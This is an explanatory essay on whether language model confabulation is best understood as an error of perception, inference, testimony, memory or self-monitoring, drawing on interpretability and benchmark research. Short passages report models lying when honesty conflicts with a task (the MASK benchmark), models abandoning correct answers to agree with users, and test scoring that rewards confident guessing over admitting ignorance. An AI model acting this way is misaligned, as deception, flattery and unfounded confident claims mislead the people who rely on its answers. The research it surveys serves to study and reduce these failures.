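# Is language model confabulation an error of perception, inference or testimony?

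## What is confabulation in a language model, and what are the candidate kinds of error?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are each built around one. Much of what these models write is accurate, but they sometimes answer a factual question with something fluent, confident and false, such as a court ruling that no court gave. Such an error is a confabulation if the model had no adequate grounds for the answer. Engineers mostly call these errors hallucinations.

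Epistemologists, who study knowledge and the justification of beliefs, sort human errors by their source. A person who believes something false may have misperceived it, reasoned badly, trusted an unreliable informant or misremembered. The source matters because different errors need different corrections. Glasses, for example, won't help someone whose informant lied. The question for a language model is which of these errors its false answers most resemble, both in how they arise and in what corrects them. This question is about function and leaves open whether a model is conscious.

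### How a model produces an answer

Before text reaches a model, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of the word DEEPSEEK, which is split into something like D/EEP/SEE/K. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds the word contains, it answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials.

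The model uses those numbers to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text until the answer is complete. The choice usually involves chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a low temperature, the software nearly always picks the most probable tokens, while at a higher one it picks less probable tokens more often (Šekrst 2026, *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*). The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs. Researchers exploit this variation by resampling, which means asking the same question again and comparing the answers.

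The probabilities come from training, which Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divide into three stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the next predictions are slightly better. From this the model learns grammar, many facts and some ability to reason. The result is a completion machine that continues any text plausibly, and a question is just more text to continue. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on pairs of instructions and good responses. In the last stage, people rank alternative responses, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and further training pushes the language model towards responses that would rank highly.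 The last two stages, together called post-training, turn the completion machine into an assistant.

A language model stores whatever it retains from its training text in its weights, not in a list of facts that it could look up. Researchers call this stored information parametric knowledge. The model can also get information from the prompt, which can include the user's question, a pasted document, or pages that a search tool has fetched and inserted (a technique known as retrieval).

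Parametric knowledge has gaps, and Kalai and colleagues show that some gaps should produce errors even when every sentence in the training text is true. Their argument is about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be inferred from patterns in other text. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The result assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text, as they tend to after pretraining. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would avoid these errors.

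### What counts as confabulation

Confabulation differs from lying, which requires saying something one does not believe. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made with the intent that the hearer accept it as true. As a proxy for a model's belief, they used the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. They then raised the same fact in a situation where honesty conflicted with the task, and counted a lie if the model contradicted its earlier answer. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so greater accuracy does not imply greater honesty. Where a model's unpressured answers were inconsistent, Ren and colleagues recorded it as having no belief, and a model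 with no belief on a matter cannot lie about it. Many confabulations probably belong in that category.

Unfaithfulness to a supplied document is also a separate failure. Huang and colleagues describe a passage that places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and a summary that moves it to "mountain ranges". The prompt contained the right information, but the model departed from it. An answer can also be true but unfaithful to its source. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a prompt which states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A model that correctly replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address has contradicted the prompt.

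The word "hallucination" has covered both failures at different times. It entered the field through computer vision, according to Šekrst, and machine translation researchers then used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. It came to mean factual error only when models began to answer questions without a source. Liu and colleagues propose to reconcile these uses by requiring every evaluator to specify a reference world (a document, a database or the real world) and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. This seems useful for building tests, but it is less useful for diagnosis because it doesn't distinguish between a misreading, a bad inference and a repeated rumour.

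Two papers from Oxford, both co-written by the computer scientist Yarin Gal, give "confabulation" nearly opposite meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with something irrelevant, such as the random seed used in sampling. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right variant of a protein (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (G12D). They exclude lies, systematic failures of reasoning, and errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from bad data.

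Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) define confabulation differently in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, as a confident wrong answer that no equivalent rewording, change of instruction or sampling setting can correct. If any of these recovers the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". By these definitions, the sotorasib error that the 2024 paper calls a confabulation is a semantic illusion.

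The two definitions overlap, so "opposite" slightly overstates the difference. A model that gives a different wrong birthday on every attempt, and never gives the right one or admits doubt, confabulates by both definitions. A model that repeats a popular misconception however the question is worded confabulates only by the second. Both groups seem to be looking for gaps in what the model knows and to disagree about how those gaps show up. Confusion over terms is widespread in the field. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from openly expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work.

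A recoverable error is a wrong answer that some equivalent rewording or resampling of the question corrects. A persistent error is a wrong answer that no rewording or resampling the researchers tried could correct. Both count as confabulation in the broad sense of a fluent, confident, false answer without adequate grounds. The label "persistent" is always provisional, because the next rewording might produce the right answer. As Kim and colleagues point out, an error can be reclassified from persistent to recoverable, but not the reverse.

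### Where beliefs come from, and how each source fails

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemology lists perception, introspection, memory, reason and testimony as the sources that can turn a true belief into knowledge. All are fallible, though philosophers disagree about whether introspection is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) distinguishes two ways that perception fails. In an illusion, a person perceives a real object that appears other than it is, as when a white wall looks yellow in peculiar lighting. In a hallucination, there is no such object, although the experience seems exactly like seeing one. People usually correct either error by perceiving more, such as by looking closer, improving the light or having someone else look. A text model's nearest equivalent to perception is registering the prompt. Taking a name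 in the prompt for a similar name would be an illusion, and registering a sentence that the prompt does not contain would be a hallucination in the philosophers' sense. A made-up fact about the outside world appears to be neither. Kalai and colleagues follow engineers in calling it a "hallucination", but warn that it differs fundamentally from the human experience.

(The "semantic illusion" of Kim and colleagues is something else again. It takes its name from a trick question, how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two" although they know perfectly well that the ark was Noah's.)

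Reason includes inference, which draws new beliefs from existing ones. An inference can go wrong even when the existing beliefs are good. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model correctly reduces 2x + 3 = 11 to 2x = 8 but then concludes that x = 3. Rechecking the steps corrects this kind of mistake without new evidence. A conclusion reached by faulty reasoning is unjustified even if it happens to be true.

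A belief based on testimony is one held on someone's word. It can be wrong because the speaker was mistaken or insincere, even when the hearer perceives and reasons correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces the dispute over how much checking a hearer must do back to the eighteenth century. Reductionists, following David Hume, require positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, let the hearer believe by default unless there is a defeater, meaning some indication that the statement is false or probably false. On either view, the remedy for bad testimony is to look into the speaker's reliability or find an independent source.

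A language model is both a hearer and a speaker in testimony. It takes in what a very large number of people wrote, first in training and then in the prompt, and it makes statements to a user who may accept them on its word. A hearer's error requires that someone else stated the falsehood first, but a speaker can state a falsehood that no one has stated before.

Memory preserves what other sources of knowledge supplied, but a person can seem to remember something without actually remembering it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* contrasts the older view of memory as a storehouse, from which people take out what they put in, with a generative view. On the generative view, recall builds a new representation from stored information, background knowledge and the present context, so distortion is unsurprising. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*,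 uses causal history to determine when a distorted memory stops being a memory. A genuine memory depends on an earlier representation, so a different original would have led to a different memory. Confabulation lacks that dependence, even if the result happens to be true. A cue can help someone recover a weak memory, but if nothing of it survives, only an outside record such as a diary will help.

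Introspection, the capacity to inspect the present contents of one's own mind, lets a person notice that no answer is coming to mind. When this fails, the person makes a monitoring error. They either do not notice that they do not know, or notice and answer anyway. A monitoring error fails to stop false content rather than producing it, so it can accompany a failure of any of the other sources.

### One invented thesis title

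On 9 May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation. None of the models searched the web. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2002), DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" (Harvard, 2005), and Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" (MIT, 2007). All three titles and years are wrong, since the dissertation dates from 2001 and has a different title. Large models seldom make this mistake about Einstein's dissertation, but Kalai is little known outside computer science.

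If the error was perceptual, the models misread the question. They might have mistaken the name for another Kalai's, or treated an unfamiliar name as a familiar one. ChatGPT's reply is evidence against the first possibility. It included the middle name Tauman, which the question had left out, so ChatGPT had apparently identified the right person.

An inferential diagnosis is plausible because all three titles suit a theorist of machine learning. The models may have identified the field correctly but inferred more about the title than the field can support. People do something similar under pressure. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports answers that non-experts gave to specialist questions from memory. One answer about Roth IRAs, an American type of retirement account, included two invented rules, a flat 15% withdrawal tax and compulsory payouts from the age of 65,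 and used only the vocabulary of financial regulation. The weakness of the diagnosis is that better reasoning would not have found Kalai's title, and could only have led the models to answer "I don't know".

The three models each gave a different title, university and year, which is weak evidence, from a single question, against a shared bad source. If the error were one of testimony, the models would have learned a false title from a web page or faulty bibliography, and models trained on overlapping parts of the web should tend to agree on it.

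According to the memory diagnosis, the real title occurred in the training text, perhaps only once, and left a faint trace that the models filled out with material from similar theses. Bernecker's criterion suggests that the answers are distorted memories if the models would have answered differently had Kalai given the thesis another title. If they would have invented the same titles anyway, they remembered nothing of the real one.

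If confabulation is an error of testimony, the fault lies in what the model asserted to the user. Wherever the title came from, the model stated it without hedging, and the user had reason to think that an unhedged statement had some basis.

A monitoring error, finally, would mean that the models had no title to give and failed to notice this or to act on it. Kalai and colleagues report a companion case that fits this closely. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. It is harder to tell whether the model failed to detect its ignorance or only failed to act on it. Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than a blank, so developers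 who train models for high scores also train them to guess.

### What each diagnosis predicts

A single invented title is consistent with several of these explanations. Telling them apart requires asking the model many questions, and it also helps to look inside the model. Researchers can read and alter a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. They look in these activations for features, which are directions that respond to one recognisable thing, such as a familiar name.

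Whether a remedy works is also evidence about the kind of error, though some remedies are more informative than others. Retrieval gives the model the right answer, which should help whether the model recalled the fact wrongly, learned a false version of it or was never trained on it, so its success does little to distinguish between these causes. Step-by-step reasoning, respelling a name and permission to abstain are more informative because each should help under some diagnoses and do little under others. The speaker and monitoring rows below overlap, since a model that detects a gap in its knowledge but answers anyway fits both.

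| Diagnosis | When errors should occur | What should be visible inside the model | Which remedy should work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual error | With lookalike names, odd spellings and letters hidden inside tokens; the model also gets the question itself wrong when it repeats or explains it | Activations that stand for the wrong name or word before any answer takes shape | Clearer input: respelling, spacing out letters, adding an identifying detail |
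| Inferential error | When the answer takes several steps; the model gets each premise right if a user asks for it separately | Correct premises, followed by a wrong intermediate or final result | Step-by-step reasoning and checking of the steps; new facts should add little |
| Testimonial error, model as hearer | Where the training text or the prompt repeats a falsehood; the same false answer recurs across rewordings, and across models with shared sources | The falsehood stored and recalled just as a true fact would be, with no sign of doubt | Correcting the training text; reliable documents and better weighing of sources |
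| Testimonial error, model as speaker | When the setting calls for a definite statement; less often where hedging is acceptable | Signs of weak grounds that the wording of the answer does not reflect | Training the model to hedge, to cite support and to assert only what it can back |
| Memory error | With facts that are rare in the training text; wrong answers resemble the truth or its near neighbours | A weak trace of the right answer, or a blend of several similar facts | Cues and rewordings if a trace survives; otherwise retrieval or further training on the fact |
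| Monitoring error | When the subject seems familiar but the particular fact is missing | Either no signal that separates known from unknown, or such a signal with too little influence on the output | Training and scoring that reward abstention; a separate detector that reads the activations |

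## Can kinds of human error be ascribed to a language model at all?

The diagnoses in the table apply words made for human failings to a program. Some philosophers think this is a mistake. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, argue that psychological words make chatbot errors harder to understand. Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, argues that a language model contains nothing that could be a mistaken belief. If either objection holds in full, there is little point in asking whether a model misperceived or misremembered.

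### Three ways a metaphor can fail

Pantsar and Fabry treat "hallucinate" and "confabulate" as metaphors and assess them with a theory that George Lakoff and Mark Johnson introduced in 1980. On this theory, a metaphor uses a familiar source domain to explain a less familiar target. For example, "I'm a little rusty today" describes a mind in terms of a machine. The metaphor succeeds if it helps people grasp the target.

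A metaphor can fail because the two domains are too different. For example, "snakes are just big worms" leaves out that a snake can kill. A metaphor can also fail because nobody knows how to map one domain onto the other, as with "mathematics is poetry", or because the source domain is unclear. "Life is hell" has an unclear source domain, since religions describe hell in very different ways and most people understand life better than hell.

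Pantsar and Fabry argue that "hallucination" is the wrong term for chatbot errors, for three reasons. First, researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination even in people. Second, hallucinations are conscious perceptual experiences, and there is no evidence that chatbots have any. Third, people hallucinate while perceiving, but a chatbot answers by producing language, which cognitive scientists class as a kind of action.

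Against "confabulation" they bring two of the three charges. The source domain is unclear, because researchers apply the word to symptoms of dementia, to the stories of young children and to healthy adults in experiments on decision-making. Narrowing the word to false memories would fix that, but then the domains become too unlike. A person who confabulates in this sense seems to remember an event from their own past, and a chatbot has no such past. People also confabulate to make sense of things that matter to them, which chatbots do not appear to do. (Pantsar and Fabry reject "bullshitting" as well, partly because it credits a chatbot with an agenda.)

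The case against "hallucination" seems right, and Šekrst likewise notes that the errors correspond to no known mental state or experience. The case against "confabulation" is weaker. Stipulating a definition answers the objection that the word's meaning in psychiatry is unclear. The other objection assumes that the relevant memory is of one's own life, but people also misremember facts, such as the capital of Australia, without seeming to recall any event. Misremembering a fact is the closer comparison for a language model.

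Pantsar and Fabry end by challenging readers to say what mental metaphors add to plain words such as "inaccurate" or "wrong". One possible answer comes from the thermostat, which Chalmers (2025) uses in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* as an example of a system that plausibly has representations and goals without having a mind. If a thermostat leaves a cold room unheated, its sensor may be reading too high or someone may have set the target too low. "Wrong" covers both faults, although they need different fixes. Saying that the thermostat misread the temperature identifies the first fault without implying that the thermostat has experiences.

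### Mácha's two problems about truth

Mácha's objection is more fundamental because it concerns what a model contains. A proposition is what a sentence states, and it can be true or false. For example, the proposition that Paris is the capital of France is true, but the word "Paris" alone is neither true nor false. Mácha argues that language models represent meaning at the level of tokens and do not represent propositions as true or false, so truth cannot constrain what they write. He calls this the truth representation problem.

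He separates it from the truth source problem, which is that nobody supplies a model with true statements reliably marked as true. Training text mixes truth with error, users may be wrong or try to mislead the model, and search results can be wrong. In large collections of text from before 2020, for instance, Pluto was called the ninth planet far more often than a dwarf planet.

Either problem could exist without the other, since a model trained only on truths might still be unable to represent them as truths, and the ability to represent truths would be of little use to a model that was given none. Mácha attributes claims that a model invents outright to the representation problem, so he expects them to persist even with cleaner data. Kalai and colleagues expect the same, but their explanation requires only that some facts are rare in the training data and that the model does not abstain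 from answering.

Mácha sets a high standard for representing a proposition. A model must have a separate unit that has a truth value, can combine with other units, and can be changed by engineers without disturbing the rest. Training or design must also link the unit to a checkable state of affairs. Current models clearly lack this separateness. In one experiment he cites, researchers corrected a model that gave the capital of Namibia as "Namibia", and the model then became less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia.

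### The dispute with Chalmers

Chalmers is more hopeful. His project, propositional interpretability, is to explain AI systems through their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that a bridge is large or aiming to win a game of chess. Ordinary belief may require a mind, so he works with "generalized" attitudes that don't require one.

Some of his evidence comes from an experiment by Meng and colleagues on the model GPT-J. Like other language models, GPT-J has a series of layers, each computing new activations from those of the layer before. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", it continued with "Paris". The researchers corrupted the activations for the tower's name, which removed the answer, and then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which brought it back. Apart from the last step before the output, certain activations in a middle layer had the most effect. Researchers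 can also alter that layer so that the model answers "Rome" and recommends flying there to see the tower. But the change is fragile. Given "Rome has a tower called", the altered model does not continue with "the Eiffel Tower".

Mácha thinks the middle layers are an unstable place to store propositions because post-training and its edits produce those layers. This appears to be mistaken, since pretraining shapes every layer and the experiment located "Paris" in GPT-J before anyone edited the fact.

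Mácha's other complaint concerns charity. Both philosophers draw on radical interpretation, which means working out from scratch what a speaker believes and means. Donald Davidson held that an interpreter must be charitable and take most of a speaker's beliefs to be true, since errors make sense only against a background of agreement. Mácha argues that language models produce too many falsehoods to be interpreted this way, and that Chalmers plays this down. Chalmers replies that people give many wrong answers too. On his view, a consistent answer suggests a belief, whether true or false, but if the answer changes with the prompt, the model has no stable belief on the matter. Mácha responds that human mistakes occur within a system of beliefs that can supply justifications, whereas a model produces truths and falsehoods by the same statistical mechanism.

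Chalmers seems to have the stronger argument about charity. The proportion of a model's output that is false is an empirical matter, and on familiar subjects current models are mostly right. His use of stability is also practical, since Ren and colleagues relied on much the same rule in their test for lying. The point about a single mechanism is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that all the errors have one cause. Human vision produces both accurate perceptions and illusions, yet psychologists can still explain particular illusions.

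Mácha also concedes more than his thesis suggests. He accepts that current models represent propositions, each spread over a vast number of vectors, and that researchers have found directions in the activations associated with truth. He is therefore objecting to the format of the representations, which matters to anyone trying to edit them but does not make error impossible.

### What a functional diagnosis requires

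Diagnosing an error can require much less than separate, editable propositions. The philosopher Harding proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents something: the pattern must carry information about it, the system must use that information in its task, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares these conditions with its own.

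The third condition, that a state must be able to misrepresent, is in dispute. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, and Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for their purposes. A theory of error needs it, because a state that could not be wrong could not be a mistake. The condition also restricts what "information" can mean. Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that, in Fred Dretske's strict sense, a state carries information only about what is actually the case, which would rule out misrepresentation. A looser sense, correlation under suitable conditions such as those of training, allows for error.

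A small network that plays the board game Othello illustrates all three conditions. Researchers could read the state of the board from its activations, including whether a black tile was on the square e4. When they changed the activations to those for a white tile, the network made moves better suited to a white tile there. Its internal record of the board was now wrong, and this error changed its play. GPT-J is a looser parallel in ordinary language, since it gave bad travel advice because of a false association about the Eiffel Tower.

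Whether to call such a state a belief depends on how strict the definition is. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's belief as a proposition to which it gives high confidence relative to the alternatives. A stricter version adds that the model must also believe everything that follows from the proposition and nothing that contradicts it. The edited GPT-J would probably meet the first definition for the tower's location and fail the second, but the edit explains the bad advice under either definition.

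### Probes for truth

In Othello, researchers know what the board looks like. For ordinary statements, they can ask whether a model's activations differ between truths and falsehoods, and they test this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fed models statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded the activations at the final full stop. For the model Llama-3.1-8B, each layer supplies a list of 4,096 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the statement is true:

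p = σ(w · h)

Here *h* is the list of activations minus their average over the training statements, *w* is the list of weights, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels. The weights define a "truth direction" in the activations. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, while a score near 0 means the probe almost always rates the false statement higher.

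In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) examined two early methods of probing models for beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell had trained classifiers on labelled statements. Burns and colleagues had searched, without labels, for a direction along which a statement and its denial have opposite values. Levinstein and Herrmann found that both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers, for example, broke down on negated versions of the statements. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that such methods were unlikely to work even if models do have beliefs. One difficulty is that a probe may pick up something that merely accompanies truth in its training examples. In the published version of the paper, they call arguments that models can't have beliefs misguided and treat the question as an empirical one.

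Later work explains part of the trouble with negation. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements about cities classified similar statements almost perfectly from the fourth of Llama's 32 layers onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes got sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" backwards, with scores near 0. In the middle layers they handled both kinds well. In the early layers, truth seems to be mixed up with whether the sentence contains "not". Truth directions were less reliable when checking a statement took several steps, such as counting how many of five listed cities are in Germany.

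In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes trained on one kind of truth work on another. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the others, but they nearly failed, scoring about 0.55, when the model abandoned its earlier answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists even though training on one kind may not find it. Ying and colleagues also found truth signals in models before any post-training, which is further evidence against Mácha's account of where such representations come from.

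A probe with only two outputs must class every statement as true or false, including statements about which the model has stored nothing. This limitation matters for confabulation. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) uses more than two classes.

The model did not write most of these statements, but confabulation concerns the model's own answers. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer trivia questions, added the word "True" or "False" after each answer, and trained probes to detect whether the added word was correct. Right and wrong answers received each word equally often, so neither the word alone nor the length or style of the answer could reveal whether the word was correct. These probes, trained on one set of questions, scored above chance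 on two new sets for all three models, with scores from 0.57 to 0.74. A probe that scores 0.74 ranks a right answer above a wrong one about three times in four, while a score of 0.57 is only slightly better than chance. Conventional probes often did better on the original questions but worse on the new ones, which suggests that they had partly learned patterns specific to one data set.

There is less evidence that models use these signals. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The effect was smallest on questions where the wrong answer was already more probable, which are the ones that most need correction. A general truth signal may therefore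 have little influence on the model's output, even though researchers can read it.

This is a bigger problem for building a lie detector than for diagnosing confabulation. Most candidate diagnoses concern particular contents, such as a wrong name or a wrong intermediate result, and the Othello and Eiffel Tower experiments show that changing such contents can change the output. Only a monitoring error requires a signal about the model's own ignorance, which researchers study separately.

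### The test for a diagnosis

The truth source problem remains, because a probe might classify a widely repeated falsehood as true. Mácha's point about entangled facts also still holds, and we can predict from it that correcting facts one at a time inside a model will damage others.

Pantsar and Fabry's challenge suggests that a diagnosis is worth making only if it predicts which questions a model will get wrong or which remedies will help. The memory diagnosis of the invented thesis titles, for instance, predicts that a cue such as the year might help the model recall the real one. If two diagnoses predict the same errors and the same remedies, we don't need both, and if a diagnosis predicts nothing, it is better just to call the answer wrong.

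## Does the model misperceive?

According to the perceptual diagnosis, a model confabulates because it takes in the question wrongly. Whether that is plausible depends on what a language model could perceive, which might be the prompt or the world that the prompt is about.

A model receives every token of the prompt exactly, with none of the dim light or background noise that makes people misread and mishear. It has no such direct access to the world. The question ChatGPT was given about Adam Kalai's dissertation included his name but not the dissertation itself. ChatGPT couldn't misread a title it wasn't shown, just as a person can't misread the spine of a book that isn't in sight. Any title it gave had to come from something other than perception. A false statement about the world therefore can't be a misperception of the world, unless the prompt contains some piece of it, such as a photograph.

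The best case for calling confabulation a perceptual error therefore concerns recognition. People sometimes mistake a stranger for an acquaintance because a face they see clearly strikes them as familiar. A model might likewise take an unfamiliar name for a familiar one and then answer as it would about someone in its training text. If so, a recognition signal should appear inside the model before the answer forms, and changing that signal should change the answer. When the model invents an answer, the signal should wrongly mark the name as familiar.

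### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal using sparse autoencoders. Each number in a model's activations helps to represent many unrelated things, so reading the numbers one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites the activations as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

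x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here *x* is the list of activations at one point in the text, each *d* is a direction, each *a* is the strength of that direction, and *b* is a constant. Training minimises the error in reconstructing *x* plus a penalty for every *a* that is not zero. As a result, only a few directions are active on any one word, and many of the directions are recognisable features.

Ferrando and colleagues tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. They looked for features that were active on one group and not the other. The features that best distinguished the two groups were in the middle layers and did so for all four types of entity. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12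 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". They found similar features in Meta's Llama 3.1.

To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the activations of the chat version of Gemma, which Google had trained to decline some questions it could not answer. With the "unknown" feature added, the smaller model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Without any intervention, it declined a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, but with the "known" feature added, it invented an answer.

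The "known" and "unknown" features act partly through attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Some of these heads carry facts about a person from the name to the end of the question. Adding the "unknown" feature made them draw less on the name, and adding the "known" feature made them draw more on it.

Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly over the full set of questions, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama. The additions were also about twice as large as the activations. The labels are rough too, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge, because a model can correctly guess facts about an unfamiliar entity.

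### The paper Karpathy did not write

Researchers at Anthropic traced how recognition fits into the rest of the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Their method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces parts of a model with a component that is trained to imitate them and is easier to interpret. The researchers then map which features strengthen or weaken others.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks something, and unfamiliar names strengthen it. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and let Claude answer. Claude said basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it apologised and said it could find no definite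 record of such a sports figure. But it named a sport more or less at random, such as chess, when the researchers switched on the "known answer" features during the Batkin question.

They also examined an error that they had not induced. They asked Claude to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. Claude answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Claude said that it could not confidently name a paper.

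The tracing suggests why the two answers differed. Karpathy's name activated several of the same "known entity" features as Michael Jordan's, though more weakly. Those features inhibited the "can't answer" group, and once Claude was going to answer, a famous deep learning paper was a plausible guess. When the researchers suppressed the "known entity" features strongly enough, Claude declined this question too.

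Anthropic explains that the familiarity features can misfire in this way when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. That doesn't quite fit the Karpathy example, where Claude seems to have had a good deal of information about him but not the particular fact.

The researchers say this account is partial. Their method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. The interventions had to be far stronger than the features' natural activity. One of them, activating the "unknown name" features, failed to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan.

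### Recognition without reliable facts

Later work distinguishes recognising a name from knowing facts about the person or thing it names. Brzezinka (2026) tested four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish models, on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* Simple measures of the activations, taken before the model wrote anything, separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing. They separated famous names from obscure real ones about as well, so the signal did not just reflect how odd the invented names looked.

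The smallest model's signal was already near the maximum, but its answers were poor. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each of 42 famous athletes and counted how many athletes each model got right every time. From the smallest model to the largest, the counts were 0, 2, 10 and 19. The marking was harsh, partly because it penalised answers that hit the length limit, but a more lenient standard still gave only 6, 16, 24 and 33. In a typical error, the model identified the person correctly but invented an achievement, such as a world championship title that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

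The models also answered questions about invented people. Of 2,520 responses to questions about athletes, a third of whom were invented, two were refusals and one was hedged. The difference between famous and invented names was easy to read from these models' activations, but the models still made up answers. This counts against the idea that false recognition causes most confabulation.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), a follow-up on twelve models, repeated the steering experiment on Gemma-4-12B, the only one that refused spontaneously. Pushing its activations away from familiarity raised refusals on famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing them towards familiarity cut refusals on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent, made-up biographies instead. Pushes of the same size in random directions produced garbled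 text and no refusals.

This supports Ferrando and colleagues' main result. However, Brzezinka altered the activations throughout the answer, so the experiment shows that familiarity can control refusal, not that it normally does. Whether a model acts on the signal appears to depend on its training. Gemma-4-12B declined 52–64% of the time when asked about real people but only 3% of the time when asked about cities. The largest models from the other three families never declined in 1,600 answers each, although their activations also separated real names from invented ones. Claude's default of declining is therefore not a general property of language models.

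### Pictures that break expectations

A model that accepts pictures as well as text can literally misperceive, because the prompt can contain the picture it is asked about. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of familiar subjects, for instance adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a third leg to a bird. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered images correctly, but on the altered ones they mostly reported what is usually there.

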